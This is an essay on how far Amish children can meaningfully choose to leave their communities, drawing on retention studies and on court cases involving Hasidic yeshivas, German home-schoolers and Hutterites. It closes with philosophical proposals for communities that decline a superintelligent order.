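It is difficult to say how much a meaningful right to leave requires. Steven Mazie, a political scientist who examined whether Rumspringa gives young Amish people such a right, thinks liberals who favor toleration greatly underestimate what it requires, while those who favor autonomy don't see how much intervention it would take to provide it. He concludes that exit is a deeply flawed test of whether a state should accommodate a minority.

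His objection is strongest if the test is all or nothing. To give an Amish girl the same chance of leaving as a suburban girl has of moving to another city, the state would have to change her school, her friends and probably her home, which would leave little of an Amish childhood. But adult classes and a few months' housing would make leaving easier without changing any church's rules. They would do little for a woman who stays because her mother would never eat at the same table with her again if she left.

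## What is known about how Amish children fare

Researchers know roughly how many Amish people stay, because many settlements publish directories of their households, and some of these list what became of the grown children. Nobody has counted the women who stay because their mothers would stop eating with them if they left. Researchers also have much less evidence about other things that judges and philosophers assume about Amish childhoods, such as how much the children learn and whether they are content.

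### Who stays

Cory Anderson told Penn State in an interview that about 85 percent of people born Amish remain Amish, and that the share seems to have risen recently. Anderson and Stephanie Thiehoff carried out the largest study so far. According to Amish America's *Study*, they combined 71 church directories into a database of 263,158 people, about 90 percent of the Amish in North America at the time. The main figures cover 2002 to 2011 and leave out anyone still in school now.

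Stricter Amish churches keep more of their children. In Ohio in 2005, the very conservative Andy Weaver Amish kept 97 percent, the Old Order 86 percent and the more relaxed New Order 60 percent. *The Retention of Young People by the Quakers and the Amish* gives these figures and points to research by Charles Hurst and David McConnell. In MAP Ministry's *New research shows diversity among US Amish groups*, Donald Kraybill, who also studies the Amish, reports that fewer than 6 percent of children leave the more traditional groups, compared with about half in the most progressive ones.

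In *Key Decisions in the Lives of the Old Order Amish*, Greksa and Korbin (2002) used the 1993 directory of the Geauga settlement in northeast Ohio to trace 3,768 adult children from 674 families. About 31 percent of those born between 1928 and 1937 had left, but only 5 percent of those born between 1958 and 1967. Thomas Meyers found a similar fall, from about 18 percent to 5 percent, in the Elkhart-LaGrange settlement in Indiana.

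The decline in the share of Geauga Amish who left began long before *Yoder*, so the ruling cannot explain all of it. The youngest group includes the first children to reach 14 after the ruling, but the share had already dropped to 17 percent for people born between 1938 and 1947, and to 11 percent for those born in the next ten years. Meyers thought the spread of Amish private schools explained part of the trend. The figures are also somewhat uncertain, because some of the youngest group could still have left after 1993, and Greksa and Korbin counted as leavers some people whose parents had not said where they were.

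### The arithmetic of growth

The Amish population rose from 177,910 in 2000 to 400,910 in 2024, according to the Young Center's *Amish Population Profile, 2024*. That is about 3.4 percent a year, which doubles the population in about 20 years. Almost none of the growth comes from converts. Anderson and Thiehoff found only 154 in nearly a century, excluding people who came from closely related Anabaptist groups.

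Family size and retention account for nearly all of the growth in the Amish population. Anderson puts the average at 6.1 children per woman. If 85 percent of them stay, each couple is replaced by about 5.2 Amish adults, or 2.6 for each parent. If mothers are 28, on average, when their children are born, and we ignore the few children who die young, the population's doubling time in years is 28 × ln 2 ÷ ln(6.1 × r ÷ 2), where r is the share who stay. The table shows the doubling time at several retention rates, with family size held constant.

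| Share who stay | Amish adults per couple | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 97% | 5.9 | 18 years |
| 85% | 5.2 | 20 years |
| 60% | 3.7 | 32 years |
| 33% | 2.0 | No growth |

So the Amish could lose two-thirds of their children in every generation and still not shrink. Even if 31 percent left, as in Geauga's oldest group, the population would roughly double each generation. Hostetler predicted at the *Yoder* trial that compulsory high school would eventually destroy the Old Order community. If he meant only that more teenagers would leave, his prediction is hard to believe, because far more of them would have had to leave than had ever left a large settlement like Geauga.

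Hostetler could have had other effects in mind. Girls who finished high school might marry later and have fewer children, which would slow growth even if they all joined the church. Small settlements are also more fragile than the total suggests. Greksa and Korbin cite a study of one in Illinois, which had recently gone through a good deal of infighting, where 51 percent left between 1936 and 1966. (It covered only 36 families.)

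### Why they stay

High retention could mean that most young people like Amish life. They might also stay because they are unprepared for any other life, or because they can't bear to lose their families. Directory entries don't show why someone stayed.

The higher retention of strict churches could mean that they offer members more, or that leaving them is harder. *Making Sect Life Better* (Wang 2009) uses an economic model in which members get more out of a church when the others are committed to it. A demanding rule, such as giving up high school, puts off the half-hearted and makes the church more rewarding for everyone else. Kraybill says that conservative groups tend to live in more secluded places, and that their restrictions can make the outside world seem distant and intimidating. Children from progressive families face a smaller change if they leave, often for a similar church that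 allows cars.

Some evidence from Geauga counts against the idea that people stay only because they have seen nothing else. Leaving became rarer as more men took jobs among outsiders. About 13 percent of families with a father in a factory or lumber yard had lost at least one child from the church, compared with 15 percent of farming families. In Lancaster County, however, an earlier study found that the children of nonfarmers were 5.7 times as likely to leave as the children of farmers.

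Amish people who work beside outsiders may still lack the qualifications for outsiders' jobs. Over the same decades, more American employers came to expect a high school diploma, so leaving the Amish with eight years of schooling probably became harder. That alone could have raised retention, even if young people liked Amish life no more than their grandparents had.

Leaving also runs in families. At least one younger child left in 60 percent of the Geauga families whose eldest child left, compared with 15 percent of those whose eldest stayed. Of the 674 families, 22 accounted for 37 percent of leavers. Leaving may be easier for someone with a sibling on the outside who can offer a bed and some company. Or several children may have been reacting to the same problem at home.

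Better data could separate these explanations. Researchers could interview seventeen-year-olds in private, before baptism, ask whether they would leave if they were sure they would have a job and still see their parents, and then find the same people at 30. Part of the questionnaire already exists. *Multiple dimensions of stress vs. genetic effects on depression* used a 15-item scale, written for Old Order Amish and Mennonite communities, with questions about how well people fit in and whether following church rules "restricts my personal desires and values". If many of those who stayed had said at 17 that the rules restricted them, contentment would be a poor explanation of retention.

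Comparing young people from the same church who attended public elementary schools with those who attended Amish ones would give some idea of how much preparation matters, although parents who choose public school may differ in other ways. The best test would be to see whether more people left after a county began offering free adult classes and temporary housing. If they did, some had presumably been staying for lack of means. If hardly anyone left, contentment and family ties would seem more likely explanations, and the interviews could help distinguish between them.

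### What children learn

*Children in Amish Society* (Hostetler and Huntington, 1971) explains how the researchers chose schools for the achievement tests that Hostetler presented at the *Yoder* trial. Most of the schools had been open for at least two years. The teachers had taught for at least three, and their communities considered them good. School boards also had to agree, and getting that agreement took two years in one community. This was a sample of the better Amish schools, which is one reason to doubt that the results applied to the rest.

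The tests may also have underrated the children. Amish teachers discouraged hurrying and told pupils to keep working at a hard question until they had mastered it, which is a bad habit in a timed exam. Nobody knows which bias was larger. Fischel calls the study "badly flawed", and it is too weak to show that Amish schools in general matched public ones.

He also explains why a one-room school has trouble teaching more than the basics. A teacher with eight grades and six subjects would have 48 lessons to give, so in a six-hour day each could last only seven and a half minutes. A child would get 45 minutes of the teacher's attention, shared with the rest of the grade, and study alone for the other five and a quarter hours. Teachers can combine grades or drop subjects, and Amish schools do both.

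Amish schools vary widely in which subjects they drop. In fieldwork described by Education Week (2006), Karen Johnson-Weiner found Swartzentruber children in upstate New York learning from nineteenth-century McGuffey's Readers. Their schools had responded to the modern world by cutting subjects. Several small, less conservative settlements also taught art, health, geography and history. Some Amish parents use public schools instead. Johnson-Weiner notes that children work on tablet computers at Mount Hope Elementary, an Ohio public school where every pupil is Amish.

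Karen Johnson-Weiner, Donald Kraybill and Steven Nolt concluded in 2013 that pupils in the more progressive Amish communities read and write English well and have sound basic math. They found no evidence about skills in the most traditional schools, whose pupils would have the most trouble living outside the Amish community.

In a study of Holmes County that Peaceful Societies summarizes, McConnell and Hurst met Amish parents who taught their children at home partly because they were dissatisfied with the teaching in Amish schools. McConnell and Hurst found little interest in schooling past eighth grade, which parents feared would make children proud. But many adults used the public libraries heavily, and some took further training in practical skills.

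### Work and pay

After eighth grade, Amish children learn mostly by working. Hostetler's book prints a week from the diary of Chester, a fourteen-year-old in Lancaster County who attended a weekly vocational class. He used marketable skills that week, concreting a chicken house, making a door for the cow stable, helping fill a silo and fixing the engine on a corn sheller.

But fewer boys now grow up on farms. In Geauga, the share of household heads who farmed fell from 31 percent in 1973 to 17 percent in 1993. By then, 34 percent worked in factories or lumber yards and 26 percent in construction. Fischel told Dartmouth that large families have split their farms into small, inefficient plots, and that people with an eighth-grade education who have to find other work have few options beyond unskilled labor.

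Wang tried to measure the exemption's effect on pay. Using the 1990 and 2000 censuses, Wang compared Amish men born before 1958, who turned 14 while the attendance laws still applied to them, with those born in 1958 or later. The comparison also included non-Amish men of the same ages to account for other changes over time. The later Amish group had 10 to 13 months less schooling and earned 20 to 34 percent less per hour. They were also 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to have left the Amish.

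Those losses are too large for the missing schooling to explain. Other research estimates that an extra year of school raises pay by 7 to 15 percent. Wang infers that the men who stood to gain most from education left the Amish after the ruling, and that their departure lowered the average pay of those who stayed. If so, part of the measured loss comes from the change in who remained Amish, not from the exemption reducing any one person's pay.

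The exact numbers are open to doubt. The census doesn't ask about religion, so Wang identified the Amish by whether they spoke Pennsylvania Dutch, their German dialect, at home, and counted anyone who was the only speaker in a household as a former member. This method misses everyone who left and stopped speaking the dialect. The comparison of pay and schooling also concentrated on Pennsylvania, Ohio and Indiana, where officials had agreed to some version of the three-hour weekly class before 1972, so *Yoder* can't have changed as much there as the comparison assumes. The Geauga directory also shows that people born from 1958 on were the least likely to leave. Wang accepts that the long-term trend in leaving was downward and describes the rise as an immediate effect of the ruling.

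The finding that less schooling went with lower pay is believable, but the size of the loss is not well established. Newer methods of finding Amish households in survey data might help. Stone, Anderson and Thiehoff (2025), in *Amish fertility in the United States*, looked for them in a large census survey using a combination of language, farming and the lack of a telephone, and checked the resulting birth rates against church directories. A study of pay would have to drop farming from these criteria to avoid missing Amish carpenters and factory workers.

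Low wages are also less of a hardship for a person whose neighbors will rebuild his barn for free. Wang found that the Amish were more likely than other people to find work, and Hostetler reported that many small firms preferred them to high school graduates. An Indiana teacher told Johnson-Weiner about a factory that required a diploma from every applicant except the Amish. A man who leaves the Amish loses the reputation with employers that made up for his eighth-grade education.

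### People who leave

Anderson says people who leave the Amish tend to stay close to Amish populations, and Fischel says their most common destination is the Mennonites, a more worldly Anabaptist group that often lives nearby. The share who take up secular life is therefore smaller than the 15 percent who leave, but nobody seems to have a good figure for it.

Hostetler thought there was little reason to give Amish children more schooling in case they left the community, because those who wanted higher education were usually motivated and able enough to get it. He offered no figures, but Wang's census data fits his view: about 15 percent of former Amish adults had stopped at eighth grade or earlier, compared with as many as two-thirds of the Amish. The census doesn't show, however, whether people studied after leaving or left because they had already studied.

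Another study, which Peaceful Societies also summarizes, surveyed people of Amish background who had gone to college. The researcher sent out 81 questionnaires and used 61 of the replies, 45 from men and 16 from women. Twenty-six of the 61 came from car-driving Beachy Amish churches, and only 25 came purely from the Old Order. Twenty-three said they had studied mainly out of curiosity and love of learning. The survey shows that some people of Amish background reach college, but it can't be used to estimate how many others tried and gave up, because it was small and covered only those who got there.

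Joe Keim's story suggests how hard the first steps of leaving can be. He left an Old Order home at 15 with $50 and a cousin, and they spent the first night in a vehicle in a stranger's garage. He went back when he heard that his father was fasting until he returned, and the fast seems to have mattered at least as much as the shortage of money. He then left and returned several more times. When he and his wife left for good in 1987, he said in WORLD's *Plain truth*, it was like an American moving to another country.

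Most accounts of leaving the Amish come from people who chose to tell them. The sociologist Caroline Faulkner used a blog post, *Why do Amish people leave their communities?*, to seek participants for a study of former members. This is a sensible way to find scattered people, but it will tend to miss those who settled quietly into a Mennonite church and those whose lives fell apart. The directories offer a better starting point, because a researcher could list everyone born in one settlement in a given year, trace those who left and compare them with their siblings who stayed.

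### Health and happiness

Hostetler's team also asked children to draw their "happy time". Amish children drew themselves baking, gathering eggs, raking leaves and looking after babies, as well as sledding and playing ball games. None of the non-Amish children drew any work, and one drew "blowing up the school". In a public school where about a third of the pupils were Amish, 18 of 28 Amish boys wanted to be farmers, compared with 3 of 38 other boys.

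This evidence is hard to dismiss, because children who spent their days beside non-Amish classmates still wanted to do their fathers' work, and many seem to have enjoyed helping with it. But a child who draws pictures of the chores that adults praise may be happy, obedient or both. One thirteen-year-old boy wrote that he wanted to be a librarian, or anything else to do with books, and the study didn't follow him to see what he became.

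Modern research on adults is more careful but measures different things. *Health Needs Assessment of Five Pennsylvania Plain Populations* (Miller, Yost and colleagues, 2019) surveyed a random sample of households in five Amish and Old Order Mennonite communities. These adults were about as likely as other Pennsylvanians to eat fruit and vegetables, much more likely to drink raw milk and be exposed to farm chemicals, and less likely to have screening exams. The random sample is a strength because it doesn't depend on who volunteers, but none of these measures shows whether people are glad they were raised Amish.

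The depression study that used the scale on church rules came closer. Nearly all of its 439 participants also completed a standard questionnaire on symptoms of depression. But a survey of people living in these communities will miss the unhappiest if they have left. Newer research has a similar problem. In January 2026, Anabaptist World carried a notice seeking participants for an Amish Research Center wellness study in Pinecraft, Florida, a winter holiday spot for Amish and Mennonite people. Volunteers with the time and money for a holiday are probably doing better than average.

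### Sexual abuse that nobody reported

In a 2020 investigation for Cosmopolitan and Type Investigations, the journalist Sarah McClure identified 52 official cases of child sexual assault among the Amish, in seven states over about two decades. Nearly all the victims she interviewed said that relatives or church leaders had discouraged them from going to the police, or that they had been raised not to seek outside help. Years later, the Associated Press reported that women in Millersburg were still asking Amish leaders to protect victims.

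These cases show that some families and churches kept serious crimes from the authorities. Church discipline can make this worse, because a member who confesses usually regains his standing within weeks and may go home to the child he abused. The cases don't show that abuse is more common among the Amish than among other people, because McClure went looking for victims and official records leave out unreported abuse.

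Anonymous questionnaires could give a better idea of how common abuse is. In the depression study, 418 of the 439 participants filled in a list of stressful experiences that included abuse, neglect and violence, so at least some people in these communities will answer such questions.

The school exemption may also make abuse harder to detect. Public high school students see teachers and counselors every day who don't belong to their church and whom the law generally requires to report suspected abuse. A girl who works at home from the age of 14 may see no such person for months. Burger relied in *Yoder* on the lack of any evidence of harm, but where families deal with abuse privately, a lack of reports is weak evidence that children are safe.

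## How courts have treated other separatist communities

In *Yoder*, Wisconsin called no witness who had grown up Amish and regretted the schooling he missed. In New York and Quebec, people raised in Hasidic communities have complained to officials and judges about the schooling they missed. Hasidic Jews are strictly Orthodox Jews who follow dynasties of rabbis. Many speak Yiddish at home, and their boys' schools spend most of the day on religious texts. They are as sincere as the Amish and depend at least as much on their schools to survive as a community, so differences in how the law treats the two groups help show which parts of Burger's argument mattered.

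### What New York requires of a private school

New York parents may educate their children outside the public schools, but the instruction must be "at least substantially equivalent" to what local public schools give children of the same age. Parents bear this duty while a child is aged 6 to 16, and they risk fines, jail or a neglect case in Family Court if they fail to meet it. *Proposed Brief of Parents for Educational And Religious Liberty in Schools* (Schick, 2026) quotes an 1874 act that already required parents to have their children taught spelling, reading, writing, English grammar, geography and arithmetic. Avi Schick is a lawyer for groups that defend yeshivas (Jewish religious schools).

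In July 2015, former pupils and parents of current pupils complained about more than 30 yeshivas in New York City. Their complaint was filed by Young Advocates for Fair Education, a group founded by Naftuli Moster, who had attended a yeshiva. The city took eight years to investigate, and finished only after the state education commissioner ordered it to. According to *Matter of Young Advocates for Fair Education, Inc. v Rosa* (Mackey, 2026), the city's June 2023 report found that several of the schools, though not all, fell short of the legal standard.

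The New York Times published a harsher account in 2022. Its reporters found that one large Hasidic boys' school in Brooklyn had given state reading and math tests to more than 1,000 pupils in 2019, and all of them had failed. They also calculated that Hasidic boys' schools had received more than $1 billion in public money over four years.

Schick's brief gives the opposite impression, citing results in which yeshivas took 19 of the top 20 places among private schools on a state English exam and nine of the top ten in advanced algebra. Both accounts can be true, because New York's more than 500 Jewish schools, with about 180,000 pupils, differ enormously. A school that barely teaches algebra is unlikely to enter anyone for the algebra exam. The results Schick cites probably come mostly from schools that nobody had complained about.

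### The 2025 law and the Court of Appeals

In 2018, the legislature gave the education commissioner the final decision on private schools with bilingual programs and long hours, many of which are yeshivas. The commissioner's 2022 regulations let a school qualify in several ways, such as through accreditation by an approved body. Local officials would review the others and help any failing school draw up a plan to improve. If the school still fell short, attending it would no longer satisfy the compulsory-education law.

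By the spring of 2025, six Brooklyn yeshivas had reached that last stage. According to the NYCLU, a civil liberties group, they had refused to take part in the review. Agudath Israel's *NY court citing new legislation stays yeshiva shutdowns* quotes a May letter in which the city told parents that all services for their children at these schools would end on June 30 and that the children could no longer attend.

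Hasidic leaders had lobbied against this kind of enforcement for more than a decade, and on May 9 they won a change in the law. Legislators put the change into the state budget, according to JTA's *NY state budget weakens yeshiva oversight in blow to secular education advocates* (2025). The education department called it "educational malpractice" (Fortis, *Albany's Blueprint for Schools*, 2025) and complained in a May 2025 statement on the budget amendments that it had not been part of the negotiations.

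The amendment lets a school qualify by giving its pupils standardized tests. During a two-year phase-in, a school that chooses this route counts as equivalent before anyone has seen a result. The New York State Education Department's *Further Interim directions to Local School Authorities (LSA) and nonpublic schools* (2025) explains, "All that is presently required is such an opt-in." A school already following a plan to fix its teaching may set the plan aside. In later years, schools can choose between a standard based on how many pupils take the tests and one based on both participation and scores. The first standard proves very little about teaching, because a pupil can take a test without having learned any of the material. It could at least produce scores for schools that have never had any.

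New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, ruled on the commissioner's regulations on June 18, 2025, in *Matter of Parents for Educ. & Religious Liberty in Schs. v. Young*. Yeshiva groups argued that declaring a school inadequate amounted to closing it and forcing parents to remove their children. Judge Rivera (2025) wrote for a unanimous court that the declaration did neither. The commissioner may find that a school is inadequate, and parents must then decide how to comply with the law.

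In practice, the New York ruling leaves the state with a very slow remedy, although Bloomberg Law's *NY Court Strikes Balance on Secular Standards, Religious Schools* (2025) presents it as giving each side something. If a school with 900 boys from 300 families is inadequate, officials can announce that, but they may need 300 Family Court cases to compel any change. According to Schick, each family could show that a boy gets the missing lessons elsewhere, and the judge would also have to find that poor schooling had harmed him or was about to. Wisconsin brought cases against three fathers, but New York seems unlikely to bring them against thousands.

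The Court of Appeals did not decide whether yeshivas could claim the exemption in *Yoder*. The groups had not appealed a trial judge's rejection of their constitutional arguments, and their main victory came from legislators.

### Yeshivas in late 2026

The education department has also tried other forms of pressure, mostly financial. It tried to stop school meals, busing, textbooks and special education services at the yeshivas it had found inadequate. In July 2025, a trial judge, Richard McNally, held that the department had acted "contrary to law" in deciding that such yeshivas no longer counted as schools, according to JNS's *NY Supreme Court rules against state, says Brooklyn yeshivahs can stay open*. Another court order went against the department in September.

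In November 2026, the dispute moved to college aid. According to The Yeshiva World's *CHUTZPAH*, the department has proposed rules that would deny state tuition grants to many yeshiva graduates, including those whose schools qualified through the new tests. The outlet is fiercely partisan, but if it describes the rules correctly, its objection is sound. A nineteen-year-old who learned little English at school and now wants to catch up would lose the grant because of a choice his parents and teachers made.

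In September 2025, four current or recent yeshiva students challenged the new law in a class action for an estimated 100,000 Hasidic and Haredi (strictly Orthodox) students, as Brooklyn Paper reported. They argue that the law deprives them of the "sound basic education" that New York's constitution promises. At a hearing in April 2026, Justice Katherine Levine doubted that students at private schools have this right. She worried that recognizing it would "open up the flood gates" to state control of religious schools, according to Bloomberg Law's *NY Yeshiva Regulation Row Could 'Open Flood Gates,' Judge Says* (2026). Five days later, she suggested that her decision might depend instead on whether the state had denied the students due process.

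The students' difficulty is that the state offered them free public schooling and their parents declined it. The parents must provide an equivalent education, but normally only officials can enforce that duty. If officials don't act, or legislators tell them not to, the child has nobody obvious to sue.

An appeals court narrowed this gap slightly on June 18, 2026, in the case that grew out of Moster's complaint. The commissioner had dismissed the group's challenges to the city's investigation because she thought the group lacked standing, meaning a sufficient stake in the matter. Mackey and three other judges disagreed. They reasoned that poor schooling can harm people long after they leave, and that children can rarely sue for themselves, so hardly anyone could complain if former students lost their standing by finishing school. The judges let the group pursue its challenges but didn't decide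 what any yeshiva must teach.

### Schooling, work and public money

Yeshiva boys spend more years in school than the Amish, and their days are long, so Burger's central point, that one or two extra years of high school would add little, does not help them. New York is asking their schools to teach English, math and science in the years when Amish children are learning to read and do arithmetic. The failed tests suggest that some Hasidic schools could not meet even White's condition of basic literacy.

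The preparation for work also differs. A judge can see that an Amish boy who builds chicken houses will be able to earn a living from it. Religious study trains boys to read closely and argue, and Schick quotes a law professor who considers this training valuable in many careers. That is plausible for boys who can also read English well. Moster said in an affidavit that his yeshiva taught him very little English, and that he struggled socially and at work as a young adult because of it. We can't tell from one man's experience how most graduates do, but he describes the kind of harm that Burger found no evidence of among the Amish.

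The clearest difference between the two groups is public money. The Amish pay school taxes and generally run their own schools without state help. The yeshivas' pupils receive publicly funded meals, transport and other services, so taxpayers have a fair reason to ask what the schools teach. But most of these services go to children because they are hungry, disabled or far from school, and withdrawing them would be a poor way to protect those children's interests. If a school doesn't provide secular teaching, it would make more sense to withhold the money for that teaching.

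The yeshivas' claim is stronger than that of the Amish in one respect. Hostetler could only predict that high school would destroy the Amish community, whereas Schick cites studies from the 1990s in which childhood attendance at a Jewish day school was the best predictor of adult religious observance. Some of that link exists because more observant parents are likelier to choose such schools. He argues that schools caused the growth of Orthodox life in New York. This supports protecting Jewish schools but not leaving English out of them, since many observant adults attended yeshivas that taught both English and religious subjects.

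Political influence helps to explain why the legislature gave in, but it was not enough to preserve the state's religious exemption from school vaccination. Legislators seem more willing to tolerate harm when it falls mainly on the group's own children than when it could also affect other children.

### Two former pupils sue Quebec

Yochonon Lowen and Clara Wasserstein, a married couple, grew up Hasidic and attended religious schools in the Montreal area. They said they had received almost no secular education and were underemployed for years after leaving the community. The future adult in Feinberg's argument is usually hypothetical, but Lowen and Wasserstein were actual examples who went to court.

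They sued in 2015, without asking for damages. The defendants included the Quebec government and several Hasidic institutions, among them a yeshiva and a girls' school in Boisbriand, north of Montreal (Trudel Johnston & Lespérance, *Demande introductive d'instance en jugement déclaratoire*, 2016). The couple wanted a court to declare that the government was failing in its duty to make sure such children received the education the law required. According to their lawyers' account, *Judgment regarding hasidic schools*, they also wanted it to declare schools offering mainly religious instruction illegal.

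A former employee of the education ministry testified that officials had known for decades that boys in the community were not getting the standard education. The witness said the law at the time gave the province little power to investigate, as Lowrie (2020) reported for The Canadian Press.

Justice Martin Castonguay of the Quebec Superior Court dismissed the suit on December 3, 2020. He expressed "profound sympathy" for the couple (The Forward, *Quebec court rejects ex-Hasidic couple's suit over lack of secular education*) and accepted that children had not received the education due to them, but he found that the ministry had acted within the laws then in force. He considered the problem already addressed, since Quebec had changed those laws in 2017 and now had an arrangement for registering Hasidic children as home-schooled so that they would also study secular subjects. He reasoned that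 a declaration should resolve a "real and current" difficulty and should not take a side in a political controversy.

The reasoning is conventional, since courts don't usually issue declarations about the past, but the effect is harsh. An eight-year-old can't realistically sue, and by the time he is an adult, the government may have changed its rules. A claim for damages would not have become outdated, but the couple would have had to prove that someone was legally at fault, and Castonguay found that the ministry was not. The New York appeals judges recognized the same problem in 2026 and gave former students a way around it, at least for challenging officials' findings.

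Castonguay may also have been too confident that Quebec had solved the problem, since the province was still fighting a Hasidic school system more than five years after he ruled. In 2026, authorities moved to revoke the licenses and end the public funding of the Belz Hasidic group's schools in Montreal. The Administrative Tribunal of Quebec overturned that decision, according to The Yeshiva World's *COURT VICTORY*.

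### Home schooling in Germany

German parents have much less freedom over their children's schooling than parents in New York or Quebec. Children must attend a public or approved private school, and parents generally can't teach them at home instead. Fritz and Marianna Konrad, devout Christians in the state of Baden-Württemberg, objected to sex education, to witches and dwarfs in the stories children read at school, and to violence among pupils. They taught their two children at home with materials from a Christian institute that supported families doing this. After German officials and courts refused them an exemption, they complained to the European Court of Human Rights, which hears claims against countries that have signed the European Convention on Human Rights.

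The European Convention on Human Rights requires governments to respect parents' right to have their children educated in line with their religious convictions. In *Konrad v. Germany* (2006), the European Court of Human Rights nevertheless rejected the Konrads' complaint as inadmissible, without a full hearing. Because European countries disagree about home schooling, the court left the choice largely to each of them. It accepted the German courts' view that primary school should introduce children to society as well as teach them facts, and that home lessons could not do this equally well even if the children learned just as much. It also accepted that German society had an interest in preventing "parallel societies", groups that live beside the majority with little contact. The court noted that the Konrads could still teach their religion after school and at weekends, and that children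 so young could not foresee the consequences of their parents' choice.

Burger treated the separateness of the Amish as a reason to exempt them. In *Konrad*, separateness is the harm that the law is meant to prevent, so a more separate community would have a weaker claim, even if its children had good test scores. This view is coherent, and children do gain something from meeting classmates whose parents think differently. But the court relied on the German judges' general assessment and did not require evidence that the Konrad children were isolated or intolerant, an approach that leaves a family little chance of proving that its own children are an exception.

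Germany enforces the rule. In August 2013, officials took four children of another home-schooling family, the Wunderlichs, into care for three weeks. The European court found no violation of the family's rights in *Wunderlich v. Germany* (2019).

### A photograph and a driving license in Alberta

The Hutterites of Wilson Colony, in Alberta, believe that the Second Commandment forbids them to let themselves be photographed. For 29 years, Alberta gave people with this objection a driving license without a photo. About 450 people held one in 2003, and a little over half were Hutterites. That year the province made photos compulsory for everyone so that it could run each face through a database to catch people applying for licenses under false names.

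Alberta offered to leave the photo off the driver's license but insisted on taking one for its database. The colony proposed licenses marked as not valid for identification. Neither side could accept the other's offer. The colony won in two lower courts, but the Supreme Court of Canada ruled for the province by four votes to three in *Alberta v. Hutterian Brethren of Wilson Colony* (2009).

Chief Justice Beverley McLachlin, writing for the majority, accepted that the rule limited religious freedom but held that the province had justified it. She reasoned that any exemption would leave a gap in the database that a fraudster might use. The Hutterites could obey both their faith and the law by hiring outsiders to drive for them, which would cost money and be inconvenient but would not take away their freedom to follow their religion.

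Justice Rosalie Abella dissented. More than 700,000 Albertans had no driving license, so their faces were already missing from the database. Adding some 250 Hutterites would increase that number by less than 0.04 percent, and the province had no evidence that the old exemption had ever led to fraud. She thought ending the exemption would seriously harm communities whose religion requires self-sufficiency and whose members need to drive to sell their produce and reach doctors.

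Justice Louis LeBel also dissented, joined by Justice Morris Fish. LeBel thought the majority had paid too little attention to the communal side of religion, and that a democratic society may have to accept a small risk to protect a freedom.

The majority had a partial answer to Abella's figures, since somebody else might present a license without a photo as an official document, while a person with no license has no card to misuse. But the colony's proposed marking would have dealt with much of this danger, and Abella's view of the burden is more convincing. Hiring drivers suits many Amish churches, but it would make a Hutterite colony depend on outsiders every day, so the dollar cost is a poor measure of the burden on its religion. The same court had treated a colony's farming as part of its religion in *Hofer v. Hofer*.

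An American driver with the same objection won. In *Jensen v. Quaring* (1985), the US Supreme Court split four to four, which left in place a lower court's ruling that Nebraska must give a Christian woman a license without a photo. That was before *Smith*, and a driver making the same claim under the Constitution today might well lose.

### Costs and outcomes

Judges and legislators have not granted exemptions according to how little harm they do. By that measure Wilson Colony had the strongest claim of all, because its exemption placed no burden on its children and created only a tiny risk for outsiders, but it lost its case. The yeshivas that teach almost no English had the weakest claim, yet they got most of what they wanted.

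The Hutterites lost largely because the majority, led by McLachlin, asked whether Alberta could justify a photo rule for all drivers, and a rule without exemptions is nearly always somewhat more effective than one with them. In *Yoder*, Burger asked what Wisconsin would lose by excusing the Amish in particular. That question favors any small group, because excusing a few hundred people rarely makes much difference to a large program. But if many small groups each pass the test, their exemptions can together do real damage, as Burger feared in *Lee*.

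Under Burger's question, a group's claim depends on its own record. Some yeshivas would struggle to match the Amish on basic schooling and preparation for work, and the Konrads might have done well if the German courts had considered how well their children were learning.

| Dispute | Burden on the believers | Cost to children | Cost to outsiders | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Yoder* (1972) | Teenagers must leave Amish life for high school | Up to two years of school, and a harder route to a diploma | Small | Exemption |
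| New York yeshivas (2015–2026) | Less time for religious study, and state review of teaching | Weak English and math in some schools | Public money for schools that fall short | Legislature loosened the rule |
| Lowen and Wasserstein (2020) | None, since the couple wanted the law enforced | Almost no secular schooling, by the couple's account | Not at issue | No declaration |
| *Konrad* (2006) | Children must attend lessons that offend the parents' faith | Less contact with other children | Possible harm to social integration | No exemption |
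| *Wilson Colony* (2009) | Members must be photographed or stop driving | None directly | Slightly higher risk of identity fraud | No exemption |

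## Proposals for communities that decline a superintelligent order

Wilson Colony lost by one vote, but human judges had heard its case, and Alberta's legislature could still have restored the exemption. A holdout community under a superintelligent ruler might have nobody comparable to ask. Most writers who have imagined similar situations did so in thought experiments, some of them unrelated to AI. Their schemes usually let a community refuse what the wider world offers, but rarely let it escape the central authority. The more detailed schemes also give that authority a substantial role in matters involving children.

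### Many communities under one authority

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick argued that people differ too much for any one society to suit them all. He listed about forty people, including Socrates, Buddha, Frank Sinatra and Elizabeth Taylor, and asked whether one kind of life could be best for each of them. He proposed instead a framework in which people form whatever communities they like and are free to leave them. Essential Scholars (2023) calls this a "meta-utopia".

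A central authority would stop communities from invading one another, settle disputes they couldn't settle peacefully, and enforce each person's right to leave. Nozick saw that leaving could get complicated, because a community might have paid for someone's education on the understanding that he would use his skills at home. It also wasn't obvious what he could take with him, a question that had divided the judges in *Hofer* four years before the book came out.

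Children posed a still harder problem for Nozick. He wrote that someone must make sure they are "informed of the range of alternatives in the world", but parents might think it important that their children not learn of a community of great sexual freedom a hundred miles away. He left this unresolved, as an example of how much thinking remained to be done.

He would let an adult give up almost any freedom, even by selling himself into slavery, but held that there are things a person may choose for himself that "no one may choose for another". If every adult signed away the right to leave, the framework would apply again when their children came of age. On this view, a vow to refuse an AI's help would bind only the people who took it, as baptism does among the Amish.

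*Nozick's Utopia and the Problem of Children* suggests that the central authority could require all parents to provide a basic education, including reading and mathematics. *Farewell to Westphalia* (2025), a book about self-governing communities that would replace nation-states, treats basic education and knowledge of other communities as rights that members can't give up, because the right to leave depends on them. A community could ban music and describe the outside world as unfavorably as it liked, but it would have to let people see that world for themselves, mostly unfiltered. Many Amish churches would fail this test, at least those that keep the internet out of the home.

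Kukathas thinks Nozick was wrong to rely on a minimal state to protect communities. *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?* reports his worry that even such a state's taxes could ruin communities that produce little surplus, which might include self-sufficient holdouts.

### A free ticket out

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander filled in much of what Nozick left open. In *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), a wizard reveals a chain of empty islands and gives a ship to any group large enough to start a colony. Each colony writes its own charter. The wizard doesn't want to rule, but he sets up a government called UniGov, which forbids wars between colonies and stops pollution that harms other islands. It also lets each colony decide how much contact it has with outside ideas. If a colony wants to live without modern technology, outsiders may not bring in televisions.

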